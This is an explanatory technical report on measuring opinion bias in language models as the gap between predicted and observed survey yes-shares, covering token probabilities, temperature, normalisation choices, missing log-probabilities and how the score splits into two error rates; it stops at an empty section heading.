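# Measuring opinion bias in language models as the gap between predicted and observed yes-answers

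## Survey answers, token probabilities and the need for a human baseline

Researchers can test whether a language model leans one way on a political question by having it predict how people answered that question in a survey and comparing the prediction with the actual answers. The bias score is the gap between the two. If a model predicts 70% yes and 55% of the people said yes, its bias score on that question is 15 percentage points. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) defined the score this way in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* and tried it on the answers of politicians elected to the Swiss national parliament.

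The gap between predicted and observed yes-answers is easy to calculate once you have the prediction, which is harder to obtain. Haller and colleagues derive the predicted percentage from the probabilities the model uses to pick its next word, rather than asking the model for a percentage. This section therefore explains those probabilities first.

### Where a yes-probability comes from

A language model processes text as tokens, which are small pieces of text. Many words are a single token, and others are split into several. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives the example of "funky", which splits into "fun" and "ky". Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To write a sentence, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation.

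The softmax function computes the probabilities from raw scores, which can be positive or negative. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the sum of them all, which makes the total 1. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through an example for the word after "So long and thanks for", with a pretend vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Raising e to those powers gives roughly 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61. Dividing each by their sum, about 7.5, gives probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

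Temperature is a number that divides the scores before softmax converts them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged. At 0.5 the gaps between the scores double, and the probability of "all" rises from 44% to 59%. At 0.1 it reaches 95%, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. The words keep the same ranking at all of these temperatures.

The probability that a model answers "yes" to an opinion question depends on the temperature, even when the model and the question stay the same. Suppose the score for "yes" is one point above the score for "no", and ignore all other tokens. The probability of "yes" is then 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. Haller and colleagues keep the temperature at 1 for all their models and list this dependence as a limitation of their method.

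Training also affects how likely a model is to answer a question. A base model has only learned to continue text. Given only a question about the retirement age, it may continue with a second question as readily as with an answer, because the web is full of lists of questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so it is much more likely to answer.

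Asking a question with no example answers in the prompt is called zero-shot prompting. When Haller and colleagues tried this on base models, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most probable next tokens, which left no usable answer to measure. Researchers can address this problem with in-context examples, which are questions with answers placed in the prompt before the target question, the one they want to study. For example, a prompt might contain a question about raising the retirement age, answered yes, and one about health insurance subsidies, answered no, followed by the target question. The examples don't change the model's weights, but they make a short answer the obvious continuation of the text.

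According to Jurafsky and Martin, examples in a prompt seem to help mainly by showing the model the task and the answer format, and even examples with wrong answers can help. Examples are therefore useful for getting a yes or a no, but a run of left-wing answers may pull the next answer to the left. For this reason, Haller and colleagues take the examples in each prompt from one real person's questionnaire and average the results across people.

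### Giving the model a political quiz

The older method of looking for political bias uses no survey respondents. Researchers give the model a political quiz and treat its answers as its opinions. They usually use the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". For each proposition, the test-taker picks one of four degrees of agreement or disagreement, with no neutral option. A scoring key then converts the answers into a position on an economic axis, from left to right, and a social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian.

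In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political quizzes to 24 chat models, ten times each. On the Political Compass, whose two axes run from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis, which is left of centre and libertarian. To test whether the lean was real, Rozado compared these averages with "politically neutral 0 values".

Researchers often had to press models for usable answers. Rozado's script retried a question up to ten times when a reply contained none of the permitted answers, which happened with 33% of GPT-4's replies, mostly because they disclaimed any political preference. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass test, 10 of which used prompts meant to force a choice (*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). When they left out the forcing instruction,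 four versions of GPT gave only one valid answer between them, and even the most compliant of the ten models tested failed to pick an option on about a quarter of the propositions.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only when forced, that side cannot justify conclusions about the model. This seems right for claims about settled opinions. A forced answer still shows how the model behaves under that prompt, but that is a much narrower finding than "this model is a left-libertarian".

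*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) still uses the Political Compass despite criticism of the quiz, but reads the answers more carefully. It takes first-token probabilities (the probability of each possible first token of the answer), averages them over two orders, and submits the most probable answers to the official website for scoring. This removes some of the noise in the answers but does not change the quiz's zero point.

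### Sixty percent yes, compared with what?

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to "yes" when asked whether digitalisation offers more opportunities than risks. We can't tell from that number alone whether the model is biased, because bias is a departure from a baseline that someone has to choose.

The simplest baseline is an even split, which needs no data. Measured against 50%, the model is 10 points too favourable to digitalisation. But people seldom divide evenly on a question, so a model that matched public opinion perfectly would look biased by this measure on nearly every question with a clear majority. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rates any prediction of survey results by the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally accurate estimate. Across 961 questions from seven survey programmes, guessing equal shares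 for all the options was as accurate as asking 4 people.

An answer key is more elaborate. Whoever wrote the quiz has decided what each answer counts for. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, describes keys like the Political Compass's as one of two common yardsticks in this research, along with data from human populations.

The Political Compass does not publish its scoring key. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and working out the weights from the coordinates it returned. Eighteen propositions count towards the economic axis, 43 count towards the social axis, and one, about restricting monopolies, counts towards neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the result by an average of 1.11 points for an economic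 proposition and 0.47 for a social one.

Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that a score of zero, the centre of the compass, is the average position of the general public, which in any case differs between societies. A model that answers at random also scores zero on average, so a central score does not distinguish it from a moderate model. A model that agrees with every statement can score towards an edge, because the scoring key gives agreement a political meaning.

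This may already have misled people about base models. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), base models came out near the centre on three political quizzes, while the report's other three methods showed a very mild lean to the left. The report suggests that base models scored near the centre because they often answer incoherently. Rozado's earlier figures fit this explanation, with an average of 42% of base models' replies being invalid, compared with 11% for chat models.

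Surveying a population gives a separate baseline for each question. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used American opinion polls for this, and Haller and colleagues used the answers of Swiss politicians. About 89% of those politicians agreed that digitalisation offers more opportunities than risks, but only about 30% agreed that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. If a model gives yes a probability of 60% for both statements, it is 29 points below the politicians on digitalisation and 30 points above them on parenting. A 50% baseline would show the same 10-point lean towards yes on both statements and miss that the gaps run in opposite directions.

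A drawback of using a human baseline is that someone has to choose the reference population, the group whose answers serve as the baseline. Haller and colleagues used 192 members of parliament, so their baseline is not the opinion of the Swiss public, let alone of the public elsewhere. Matching the reference population is also not good in itself. Santurkar and colleagues point out that exactly matching the opinions of the US population may not be desirable, and they treat alignment with human opinion as dependent on the group used for comparison. A bias score of zero means that a model's average prediction agrees with the answers of one group, which may be lopsided or wrong.

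### A leaning or a forecast

That leaves open what the 60% is a probability *of*.

On one reading, the yes-probability is the model's own leaning. The researcher asks for the model's view, without reference to any person, and takes a high yes-probability as a strong lean towards yes. Santurkar and colleagues come close to this when they take the next-token probabilities of the answer options, rescale them to add up to 1, and call the result the model's "opinion distribution". However, they say in a footnote that they do not think language models have opinions of their own, and that the models reflect the opinions of the humans involved in their design.

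The 60% can also be read as a forecast of what somebody answered. If 89% of a group said yes, a forecast of 60% was off by 29 points, whereas a leaning of 60% differs from the group's without being wrong. A model's forecast can also differ from its own view. A model that rejects a statement when asked for its own view might still predict correctly that most members of parliament accept it.

Haller and colleagues calculate the bias score from a task they devised called Questionnaire Modeling. For each respondent in the sample, the model predicts the answer to the target question from a prompt containing that person's answers to 60 other questions. The bias score is the average probability the model gives to "yes", counting only "yes" and "no" as possible answers, minus the share of respondents who answered yes.

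Haller and colleagues anticipate the objection that zero-shot answers might reveal a model's underlying predispositions more directly. They reply that their notion of bias is "explicitly contextual", so a model is biased if it ignores a respondent's other answers and defaults to one side of a disputed issue, regardless of how it would answer without that context. This position is coherent, but they acknowledge that a large model with a low bias score may still show biases when it has no context. The score therefore gives only indirect evidence of what a chatbot tells a user who asks for its view.

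Token probabilities can be poor even as forecasts. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told a model the coin's odds and had it simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" were far from the stated odds. The results were much closer when the model wrote out the odds or a run of 30 flips.

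Survey questions showed the same pattern. Meister and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which on a yes/no question is the gap between the predicted and actual yes-share. GPT-4's written percentages missed the distribution of human answers by 0.229 on average, and its raw token probabilities missed by 0.550. The raw token probabilities were therefore less accurate on this test than guessing equal shares for every answer, which would have missed by 0.363.

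The two kinds of forecast still differ in models newer than GPT-4. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) had three open models predict the opinions of particular groups on World Values Survey questions. The answer with the highest token probability differed from the answer with the highest written percentage on 37% of the questions. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared written percentages with tallies of a model's answers to repeated prompts. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they wrote percentages, while models built to imitate human behaviour tended to be more accurate when their answers were tallied. To forecast survey results, Bang and colleagues asked most of their models directly for percentages. The best model's forecasts were as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents on older surveys and 49 on polls taken after its training.

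How much extreme token probabilities distort the bias score depends on whether the model can distinguish between respondents. Suppose 60% of a group said yes, and the model always puts the probability of yes at either 95% or 5%. If it favors the correct answer for every respondent, its average prediction is 59% and the bias score is −1 point. If it cannot distinguish between them and gives everyone 95%, the score is +35 points, even if the same model would have written 60% when asked for a percentage.

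## How the bias score is computed

To compute a bias score, a researcher runs the model once for each respondent and reads its next-token probabilities where the answer to the target question should begin. The remaining arithmetic is short but involves several choices, some of which can change the score by ten points or more.

### From token probabilities to a score

A model usually spreads the probability of "yes" over several tokens, because "yes", "Yes" and "YES" are different tokens and many vocabularies also have versions that begin with a space. Haller and colleagues add up the probabilities of the upper-case and lower-case variants of "yes", and do the same for "no". *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026), a method for correcting models' preferences for particular answer words, adds up the versions with and without a leading space.

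Leaving out a spelling can reverse the result. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.10, "no" 0.30 and "No" 0.05. Adding up the spellings gives 0.50 for yes and 0.35 for no. If a script counts only the lower-case words, the totals are 0.10 for yes and 0.30 for no, and the model appears to lean towards no.

Software usually returns the natural logarithm of each probability, called a log-probability, so the researcher has to convert these back to probabilities before adding them. Log-probabilities of −1.2 and −2.3 correspond to 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.40. Adding the log-probabilities directly would multiply the probabilities and give 0.03.

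Write yesᵢ for the total probability of all spellings of "yes" in the prompt for respondent i, and noᵢ for the total for "no". The normalised yes-probability for that respondent is

pᵢ = yesᵢ / (yesᵢ + noᵢ)

Let aᵢ be 1 if the respondent really answered yes and 0 if they answered no. With n respondents, the bias score is

bias score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n − (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

The first term is the model's average prediction and the second is the observed yes-share. Here is an invented example with five respondents.

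| Respondent | Probability of "yes", all spellings | Probability of "no", all spellings | Normalised yes-probability | Real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.80 | yes |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.60 | yes |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.90 | yes |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.30 | no |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 | no |

For respondent 1, the normalised probability is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. The five respondents' normalised probabilities add up to 3.20, so the average prediction is 64%. Three of the five respondents said yes, so the observed yes-share is 60% and the bias score is 64 − 60 = +4 percentage points.

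Subtracting each person's real answer from the prediction and then averaging gives the same result. The differences are −0.20, −0.40, −0.10, +0.30 and +0.60, and their average is +0.04. The predictions were too low for the three people who said yes and too high for the two who said no, and these errors largely cancelled out.

Survey answers are often not a plain yes or no, so the observed yes-share also depends on how they are counted. The politicians in Haller and colleagues' data rated the target statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted the three agreeing points as yes and the three disagreeing points as no, and discarded the midpoint. Of the 1,344 possible answers from 192 politicians on seven statements, 1,222 remained. If 40 people agree with a statement, 20 are neutral and 40 disagree, the yes-share is 50% without the neutral answers and 40% with them in the denominator.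 Discarding neutral answers at least matches the model's side of the calculation, where only "yes" and "no" count.

### What dividing by yes plus no leaves out

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.01 and all other tokens together 0.97. The normalised yes-probability is 0.02 / 0.03, or 67%. A model that gives "yes" 0.60 and "no" 0.30 gets the same 67%. The bias score does not distinguish the two models, although the second was answering the question and the first was almost certainly about to write something else, such as a refusal or a remark about the topic.

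There are still good reasons for the division. Without it, probability on other words would count as "not yes", and a model that tends to evade questions would look biased against every statement. In the five-person example, the plain probabilities of "yes" average 50%, so the score would be −10 points instead of +4. The ratio also has a clear interpretation as the probability of "yes" given that the model's next token is one of the two answers.

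Researchers also use the same ratio outside opinion research. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, had models predict facts about Americans from census data, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. They divided the probability of answer A by the sum of the probabilities of A and B, then averaged the result over both orders of the options. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, applied the ratio to "yes" and "no" answers on logic puzzles.

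But a ratio of two tiny numbers can change a lot when either number changes slightly. If 0.01 of probability moves from the other tokens to "no", the first model's 67% drops to 50%, while the second model's drops only to 66%. A slight rewording of the prompt could easily shift that much probability.

A researcher can reveal the problem by reporting the average of yesᵢ + noᵢ next to the bias score. This average is 0.03 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. In-context examples also help because they raise the sum.

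The order of dividing and averaging also matters. Suppose a survey has two respondents, and the model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 for the first and 0.01 and 0.04 for the second. Dividing each "yes" probability by the sum of that respondent's two probabilities gives 67% and 20%, which average 43%. Averaging the probabilities across respondents before dividing gives 0.305 / 0.475, or 64%, which is 21 points higher.

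Haller and colleagues divide first and then average, so each respondent has equal weight. This seems better, because the observed yes-share also weights respondents equally. Dividing last gives more weight to respondents for whom the model put more probability on the two answers. The drawback of dividing first is that the second respondent above counts in full, even though the model put only 5% of its probability on the two answers.

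### When "yes" or "no" is missing from the list

Many interfaces return only the k most probable tokens, known as the top-k. Haller and colleagues use the top ten, which may not include both answers, and treat any token outside the list as having zero probability.

If only one of "yes" and "no" is missing from the list, treating its probability as zero makes the normalised yes-probability 0% or 100%. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.03, "no" is absent, and the last token listed has a probability of 0.004. The normalised yes-probability would be 100%, but "no" could have a probability of up to 0.004, so the true figure could be anywhere from 88% to 100% (lower still if several spellings of "no" are missing). Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which is about detecting unannounced changes to hosted models. They assigned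 missing tokens the lowest probability on the list, which would give 88% here.

If both answers are missing, the formula becomes 0 / 0, which is undefined. Haller and colleagues record this case as −1 when they compute personalization accuracy, the share of respondents whose own answer the model predicts correctly. Since −1 never matches a real answer, the case counts as an error. The bias score needs some other treatment because it averages predicted probabilities, and −1 is not a valid probability.

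The choice of treatment can matter a lot in a small sample. Suppose the model in the five-person example had given respondent 5 a probability of 0.003 for "yes" and 0.002 for "no", and neither answer was on the list. The hidden ratio would still be 60%, and the other four respondents would be unchanged.

| Treatment of respondent 5 | Average prediction | Observed yes-share | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
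| Obtain the two missing probabilities | 64% | 60% | +4 |
| Enter 50% | 62% | 60% | +2 |
| Enter 0% | 52% | 60% | −8 |
| Leave out of the prediction only | 65% | 60% | +5 |
| Leave out of both averages | 65% | 75% | −10 |

If the model fails to answer for a person, entering 0% counts the failure as a "no". This is hard to justify, but a script that replaces undefined values with zero will do it without warning. Entering 50% pulls the average towards the middle regardless of what the model would have answered. Leaving the person out of only the predicted average means comparing two different groups of people. Leaving them out of both averages makes the comparison fair but changes the reference population, and does so unevenly if the model fails to answer more often for respondents on one side of the issue.

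The best way to handle missing probabilities is to obtain them, and one way to do so is forced completion. The researcher supplies "yes" as the answer and reads off the probability the model gave to that token, then repeats this with "no" and with every other spelling. Haller and colleagues did this for the largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 405B, because the hosting service returned only the probability of the token actually generated. This method works however improbable the answer is, but it requires an extra run for each spelling.

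Another way is to block every token except the permitted answers. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) includes this among eight methods of getting survey answers from a model. Softmax then divides the probability among the remaining tokens in their original proportions, so for a yes/no question this gives the same ratio, yes / (yes + no). Blocking therefore prevents missing values but doesn't solve the other problem, because a model that put little probability on either answer still gets 67%.

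Ahnert and colleagues also tried starting the model's reply with "My answer is" and reading the probabilities after those words. Unlike blocking, this changes what the model is likely to write next. They compared both methods with plain first-token probabilities, using ten open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and four political surveys. The opening words brought the predicted distributions closer to the real ones in the two German election surveys, by 12 and 20 points of total variation distance, but made no significant difference in the two American surveys. Blocking other tokens didn't significantly improve the predictions for any of the four surveys, and made them worse by about 10 points for one American survey. The German questions had nine or ten options each, so the gains may not carry over to yes/no questions.

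Reporting no score is better when most of the answers are missing. Haller and colleagues did this for base models without in-context examples. Ahnert and colleagues were stricter in parts of their analysis, excluding any result with more than 10% invalid answers.

### How temperature changes the score

Because temperature divides the model's raw scores before softmax, it changes the normalised yes-probability and with it the bias score. The formula is simple when each answer has one spelling. Let d be the raw score of "yes" minus the raw score of "no", and T the temperature. Softmax divides both answers by the same total, which cancels out in the ratio, leaving

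p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose 70% of the people surveyed said yes, and the model has a gap of 1 for all of them. The table shows the resulting bias scores and those for the original five-person example, with all spellings of an answer counted as one token.

| Temperature | Normalised yes-probability at a gap of 1 | Bias score if 70% said yes | Bias score in the five-person example |
|---|---|---|---|
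| 0.5 | 88% | +18 | +9 |
| 1 | 73% | +3 | +4 |
| 2 | 62% | −8 | −2 |

Both scores change sign between temperatures of 1 and 2, although the model, the question and the people stay the same.

Extreme temperatures change what the score measures. As the temperature approaches zero, every normalised probability approaches 0% or 100%, and the average becomes the share of respondents for whom the model prefers yes. In the example, that share is four out of five, which gives a bias score of +20. At very high temperatures, every probability approaches 50%, so the score approaches 50% minus the observed yes-share, whatever the model has learned. In the example, that is −10.

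Checking other temperatures doesn't require running the model again. Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that turning raw scores into log-probabilities shifts them all by the same constant. The difference between two log-probabilities therefore equals the difference between their raw scores. For example, if the log-probabilities are −0.5 for "yes" and −1.5 for "no", the raw scores differ by 1, and the researcher can put that difference into the formula at any temperature.

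When an answer has several spellings, the temperature adjustment has to come before adding their probabilities. Suppose "yes" and "Yes" have probabilities of 0.25 each and "no" has 0.50, so the normalised yes-probability is 50% at temperature 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before normalising, which gives 0.125 for the two spellings of yes combined and 0.25 for no, or a yes-probability of 33%. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which gives 59%. Splitting yes between two spellings therefore lowers the yes-probability at low temperatures.

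Haller and colleagues set every model to temperature 1, but models at the same temperature can still differ in how sharp their answer distributions are. In Cruz and colleagues' income predictions, the ratios from base models bunched around 50%, while those from instruction-tuned models were often close to 0% or 100%, much as if the temperature had been lowered. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version at temperature 1 may therefore measure a difference in sharpness as well as in leaning. Computing the score at several temperatures would show how much this affects the result. A score that changes sign across temperatures is weak evidence of bias in either direction.

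### Which models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read the probability of every token in its vocabulary. Providers of hosted models usually return only a few of these probabilities, or none. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues sent test requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that replied (an endpoint is one model served by one provider), 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks AI and Azure returned five per token, xAI eight and the others 20. When only five are returned, "yes", "Yes", "no" and "No" can take up four of the places.

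Token probabilities are still fairly easy to get for open-weight models. DeepInfra, a company that hosts them, offers probabilities for up to 20 alternatives per token, according to its 2026 documentation. The most capable closed models are harder to measure because most of them write out reasoning before they answer, and their interfaces tend not to provide probabilities when the model reasons this way.

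According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". Among OpenAI's current models, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so the bias score cannot be computed for those two in its original form, which requires log-probabilities.

Even with reasoning off, a model may not return enough token probabilities to compute the ratio, which requires at least two. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users tested the previous generation in this mode. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the top token but produced a server error when asked for two or more, although a later test of GPT-5.4 succeeded with 20.

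Log-probabilities also seem to be less available from Google's newer models. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, one user reported getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Hosted models that return probabilities don't always return the same ones for the same prompt. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks, and the log-probabilities fluctuated around their averages. One cause is that a provider processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests affects the result. Changes to the model or the provider's software can cause larger shifts. Over more than four months, Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 suspected changes among 189 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. A bias score from a hosted model is therefore hard to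 reproduce if the researcher doesn't record the provider and the date, and it may be hard to reproduce even with that record.

### Counting answers instead

Without token probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model says yes in 60 of 100 valid replies, the estimate of the normalised yes-probability is 60%. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is

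√(p(1 − p) / k)

where p is the true probability and k the number of valid replies. For a probability of 60% and 100 replies, it is 4.9 points. Getting it down to 1 point takes 2,400 replies, which would be expensive if every respondent needed that many.

The bias score uses only the average prediction over respondents, so chance errors in separate replies partly cancel out. With 192 respondents, the standard error of this average is at most 3.6 points with one valid reply per respondent and at most 1.1 points with ten. These limits cover only the randomness in the model's replies; the choice of respondents adds further uncertainty.

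The order of operations also matters when some replies are invalid. If a researcher collects one reply per respondent, discards everything except yes and no, and counts the rest, respondents for whom the model seldom gives a valid answer mostly drop out of the count. With many respondents like the two described earlier, half with yes and no probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 and half with 0.01 and 0.04, the share of yes-answers would approach 64%, while Haller and colleagues' formula gives 43%. To match the formula, the researcher has to keep asking until every respondent has the same number of valid replies, which takes about 20 attempts per valid reply for the second kind of respondent.

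Temperature can also be a problem, because the counts depend on the model's temperature. Under OpenAI's guide, developers must also remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so a researcher cannot then set GPT-6 Astra to temperature 1 to match the other models in a comparison. Wang and Shi faced a similar mismatch when they could not get the probabilities they needed from OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They scored only the answers those two models wrote, and warned that the results were not directly comparable with those for the other models.

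Reasoning models need to be run several times even when their probabilities are available. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities for the first token after the reasoning ends. By then the reasoning may have already settled the answer, so the probability of "yes" applies only to that line of reasoning. If six out of ten runs end with "yes" at 99% and the other four with "yes" at 1%, the model's overall yes-probability is about 60%, far from the value in any single run.

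## What the sign and size of the score can mean

A positive bias score means the model overestimates how many people said yes, and a negative score means it overestimates how many said no. Whether "yes" is the left-wing or the right-wing answer depends on the statement. The size of the score is harder to interpret, because it depends on how evenly people were split and on how accurate the model is.

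### The limits of the score

The average prediction must lie between 0% and 100%, so if the observed yes-share is h, the score must lie between −h and 1 − h. For the statement about digitalisation, which 89% of the Swiss politicians accepted, the score can range from −89 to +11 points. For the statement about stay-at-home parents, which 30% accepted, it can range from −30 to +70. A score of +10 is therefore almost the maximum for the digitalisation statement but fairly small for the one about parents.

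Researchers can also use the limits to check the arithmetic. Haller and colleagues report a score of −94.5 on digitalisation for the base version of OLMo 7B, an open-weight model, but the limit is −88.9. The model always answered no, so it should have been right for the 11% of politicians who disagreed, but its accuracy was only 4.1%. Probably neither yes nor no was among the ten most probable tokens for many of the politicians, and the calculation dropped those politicians from both averages. The percentages fit 171 politicians, with 127 left after the others were dropped. If 120 of the 127 said yes, the yes-share is 94.5%, which matches the size of the score. The missing answers seem to have changed the reference population and therefore the limit.

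Rewording a statement as its opposite should reverse the sign. Suppose the new statement denies that digitalisation offers more opportunities than risks. If everyone who said yes to the original now says no, the yes-share becomes 1 − h. A model that understands the change should turn its average prediction p into 1 − p. The new score is then

(1 − p) − (1 − h) = −(p − h)

The model in the earlier example, which predicted 60% yes, scored −29 on the original statement. On the reworded one it should predict 40%, against a yes-share of 11%, and score +29. If both versions give a negative score, the model is favouring the word "no" at least partly regardless of the content. The survey usually asked only one version, so this check has to assume a yes-share of 1 − h for the other, although people don't always answer opposite statements consistently.

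### Splitting the score into two errors

A model can err by giving too much probability to "yes" for people who said no, or too much to "no" for people who said yes. Let u be the average yes-probability among the people who said no, and v the average no-probability among the people who said yes. The people who said no make up 1 − h of the total, so

average prediction = (1 − h)u + h(1 − v)

Subtracting h gives

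bias score = (1 − h)u − hv

In the five-person example from the previous section, the two people who said no had yes-probabilities of 0.30 and 0.60, so u is 0.45. The three who said yes had no-probabilities of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.10, so v is about 0.23. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.23, or 0.18 − 0.14, which is the same +4 points as before.

Epidemiologists use this formula for surveys that estimate how common a disease is by counting positive tests. In these surveys, u is the share of unaffected people who test positive and v is the share of affected people who test negative. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity* (Haile and Kronthaler, 2025) applies it to a study that tested Swiss schoolchildren for coronavirus antibodies between 2020 and 2022. The test missed 6% of children with antibodies and wrongly flagged 0.8% of those without. In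 June 2020, when 4% of the children tested positive, the expected error was +0.5 points. Two years later, when 94.5% tested positive, the expected error of the same test was −5.6 points, because there were far more children with antibodies to miss.

In the same way, a language model with the same u and v on two questions can have a positive bias score on one and a negative score on the other, because people answered the questions differently. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) shows that with fixed error rates, the two kinds of error cancel out at only one true share, which is u / (u + v) in this report's notation. For the antibody test, that share is about 12%.

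More data doesn't help with this kind of error. Kloos and colleagues imagine software that recognises 98% of roofs with solar panels and 97% of roofs without them. In a town with 1,000 houses, 100 of which have panels, it counts 125 roofs with panels instead of 100. In a city ten times as large, it counts 1,250 instead of 1,000.

### When the errors cancel

A model can be wrong about everyone and still score zero. In an example from Haller and colleagues, half the respondents answer yes, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 51% for every respondent. Both u and v are then 0.51, and the score is 0.5 × 0.51 − 0.5 × 0.51 = 0. The score would also be zero if the model gave the wrong answer a probability of 99% every time.

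A model that is wrong about everyone can score zero only when people divide fairly evenly. Such a model gives every wrong answer more than 50%, so u and v both lie between 0.5 and 1, and the errors can balance only if h is between a third and two thirds. On digitalisation, it would score −33 points or lower. A score near zero is therefore least informative about accuracy on closely divided questions, which are often the politically interesting ones.

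Researchers who use software to estimate how common something is have long distinguished the accuracy of that estimate from the accuracy of individual predictions. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) relates the accuracy of individual predictions to the sum of false positives and false negatives, and the accuracy of the estimated share to the difference between them. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) gives an example of an imperfect classifier that counts 1,000 positive cases, the correct number, because its mistakes cancel out.

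The bias score is the difference between the two parts of the formula, so it doesn't show their sum. In the five-person example, the parts were 18 and 14 points, which gives a bias score of +4. Their sum, 32 points, is the average probability that the model put on the wrong answer.

Conversely, a perfectly accurate model can score well away from zero, because personalization accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives the higher probability. Suppose people split evenly between yes and no, and a model gives 95% to "yes" for everyone who said yes and 60% to "no" for everyone who said no. Its accuracy is 100%, but its score is 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.05, or +17.5 points. With an even split, a perfectly accurate model can score anywhere between −25 and +25 points.

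Whether this model is biased depends partly on how bias is defined. It gives a much lower probability to "no" when "no" is correct than to "yes" when "yes" is correct, which could well reflect a lean towards "yes". But someone who saw only its most probable answers would find no errors. Lowering the temperature towards zero would remove the score, because the probability of each correct answer would approach 100%.

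### Why inaccuracy can look like bias

Suppose a model makes equal errors on both sides, so that u and v have the same value e. The formula becomes

bias score = (1 − h)e − he = e(1 − 2h)

The score is zero only if e is zero or people divided evenly between yes and no. Otherwise, it indicates a bias against the majority's answer, even though the model treats the two answers alike.

| Observed yes-share | Score if e = 10% | Score if e = 20% | Score if e = 50% |
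|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +4 | +8 | +20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | −4 | −8 | −20 |
| 89% | −8 | −16 | −39 |

A model with an error of 20% on each side would score −16 on digitalisation and +8 on stay-at-home parenting, because its average predictions are too close to 50% on both questions. A reader might mistake these scores for distrust of technology and traditional views on the family.

The last column covers models whose predictions reflect neither the differences between respondents nor which answer is more common. A model that gives everyone 50% belongs there. So does a model that picks an answer at random for each respondent and gives it a probability of 100%, since it will be wrong for about half of each group.

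Base models are especially likely to have this problem because their probabilities tend to bunch around 50%, as in the income predictions by Cruz and colleagues. The two Llama base models that Haller and colleagues tested fit this pattern on the two lopsided questions, scoring about +20 on parenting and −25 on digitalisation. A model that always gave 50% would have scored +20 and −39. These scores are therefore weak evidence of opinion bias about parents or technology.

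The formula can be rearranged to separate this pull towards one half from the rest of the score. Let e now be the average of u and v, and let d be half of u − v. Then

bias score = e(1 − 2h) + d

In the five-person example, e is 34% and d is +11 points. The pull towards one half contributes −7 points because 60% of the people said yes. Adding d gives a score of +4 points, which understates how much the model favoured "yes".

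As a measure of bias, d can also mislead, because it can be far from zero when a model has correctly learned the majority's view. Suppose 89% of respondents said yes, and a model that can't distinguish between them predicts 89% for everyone. Its score is zero, which seems right, but u is 0.89 and v is 0.11, so d is +39 points. Reporting u and v next to the score would show readers which kind of model they are dealing with, and it requires no extra runs.

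### How much of the score could be chance

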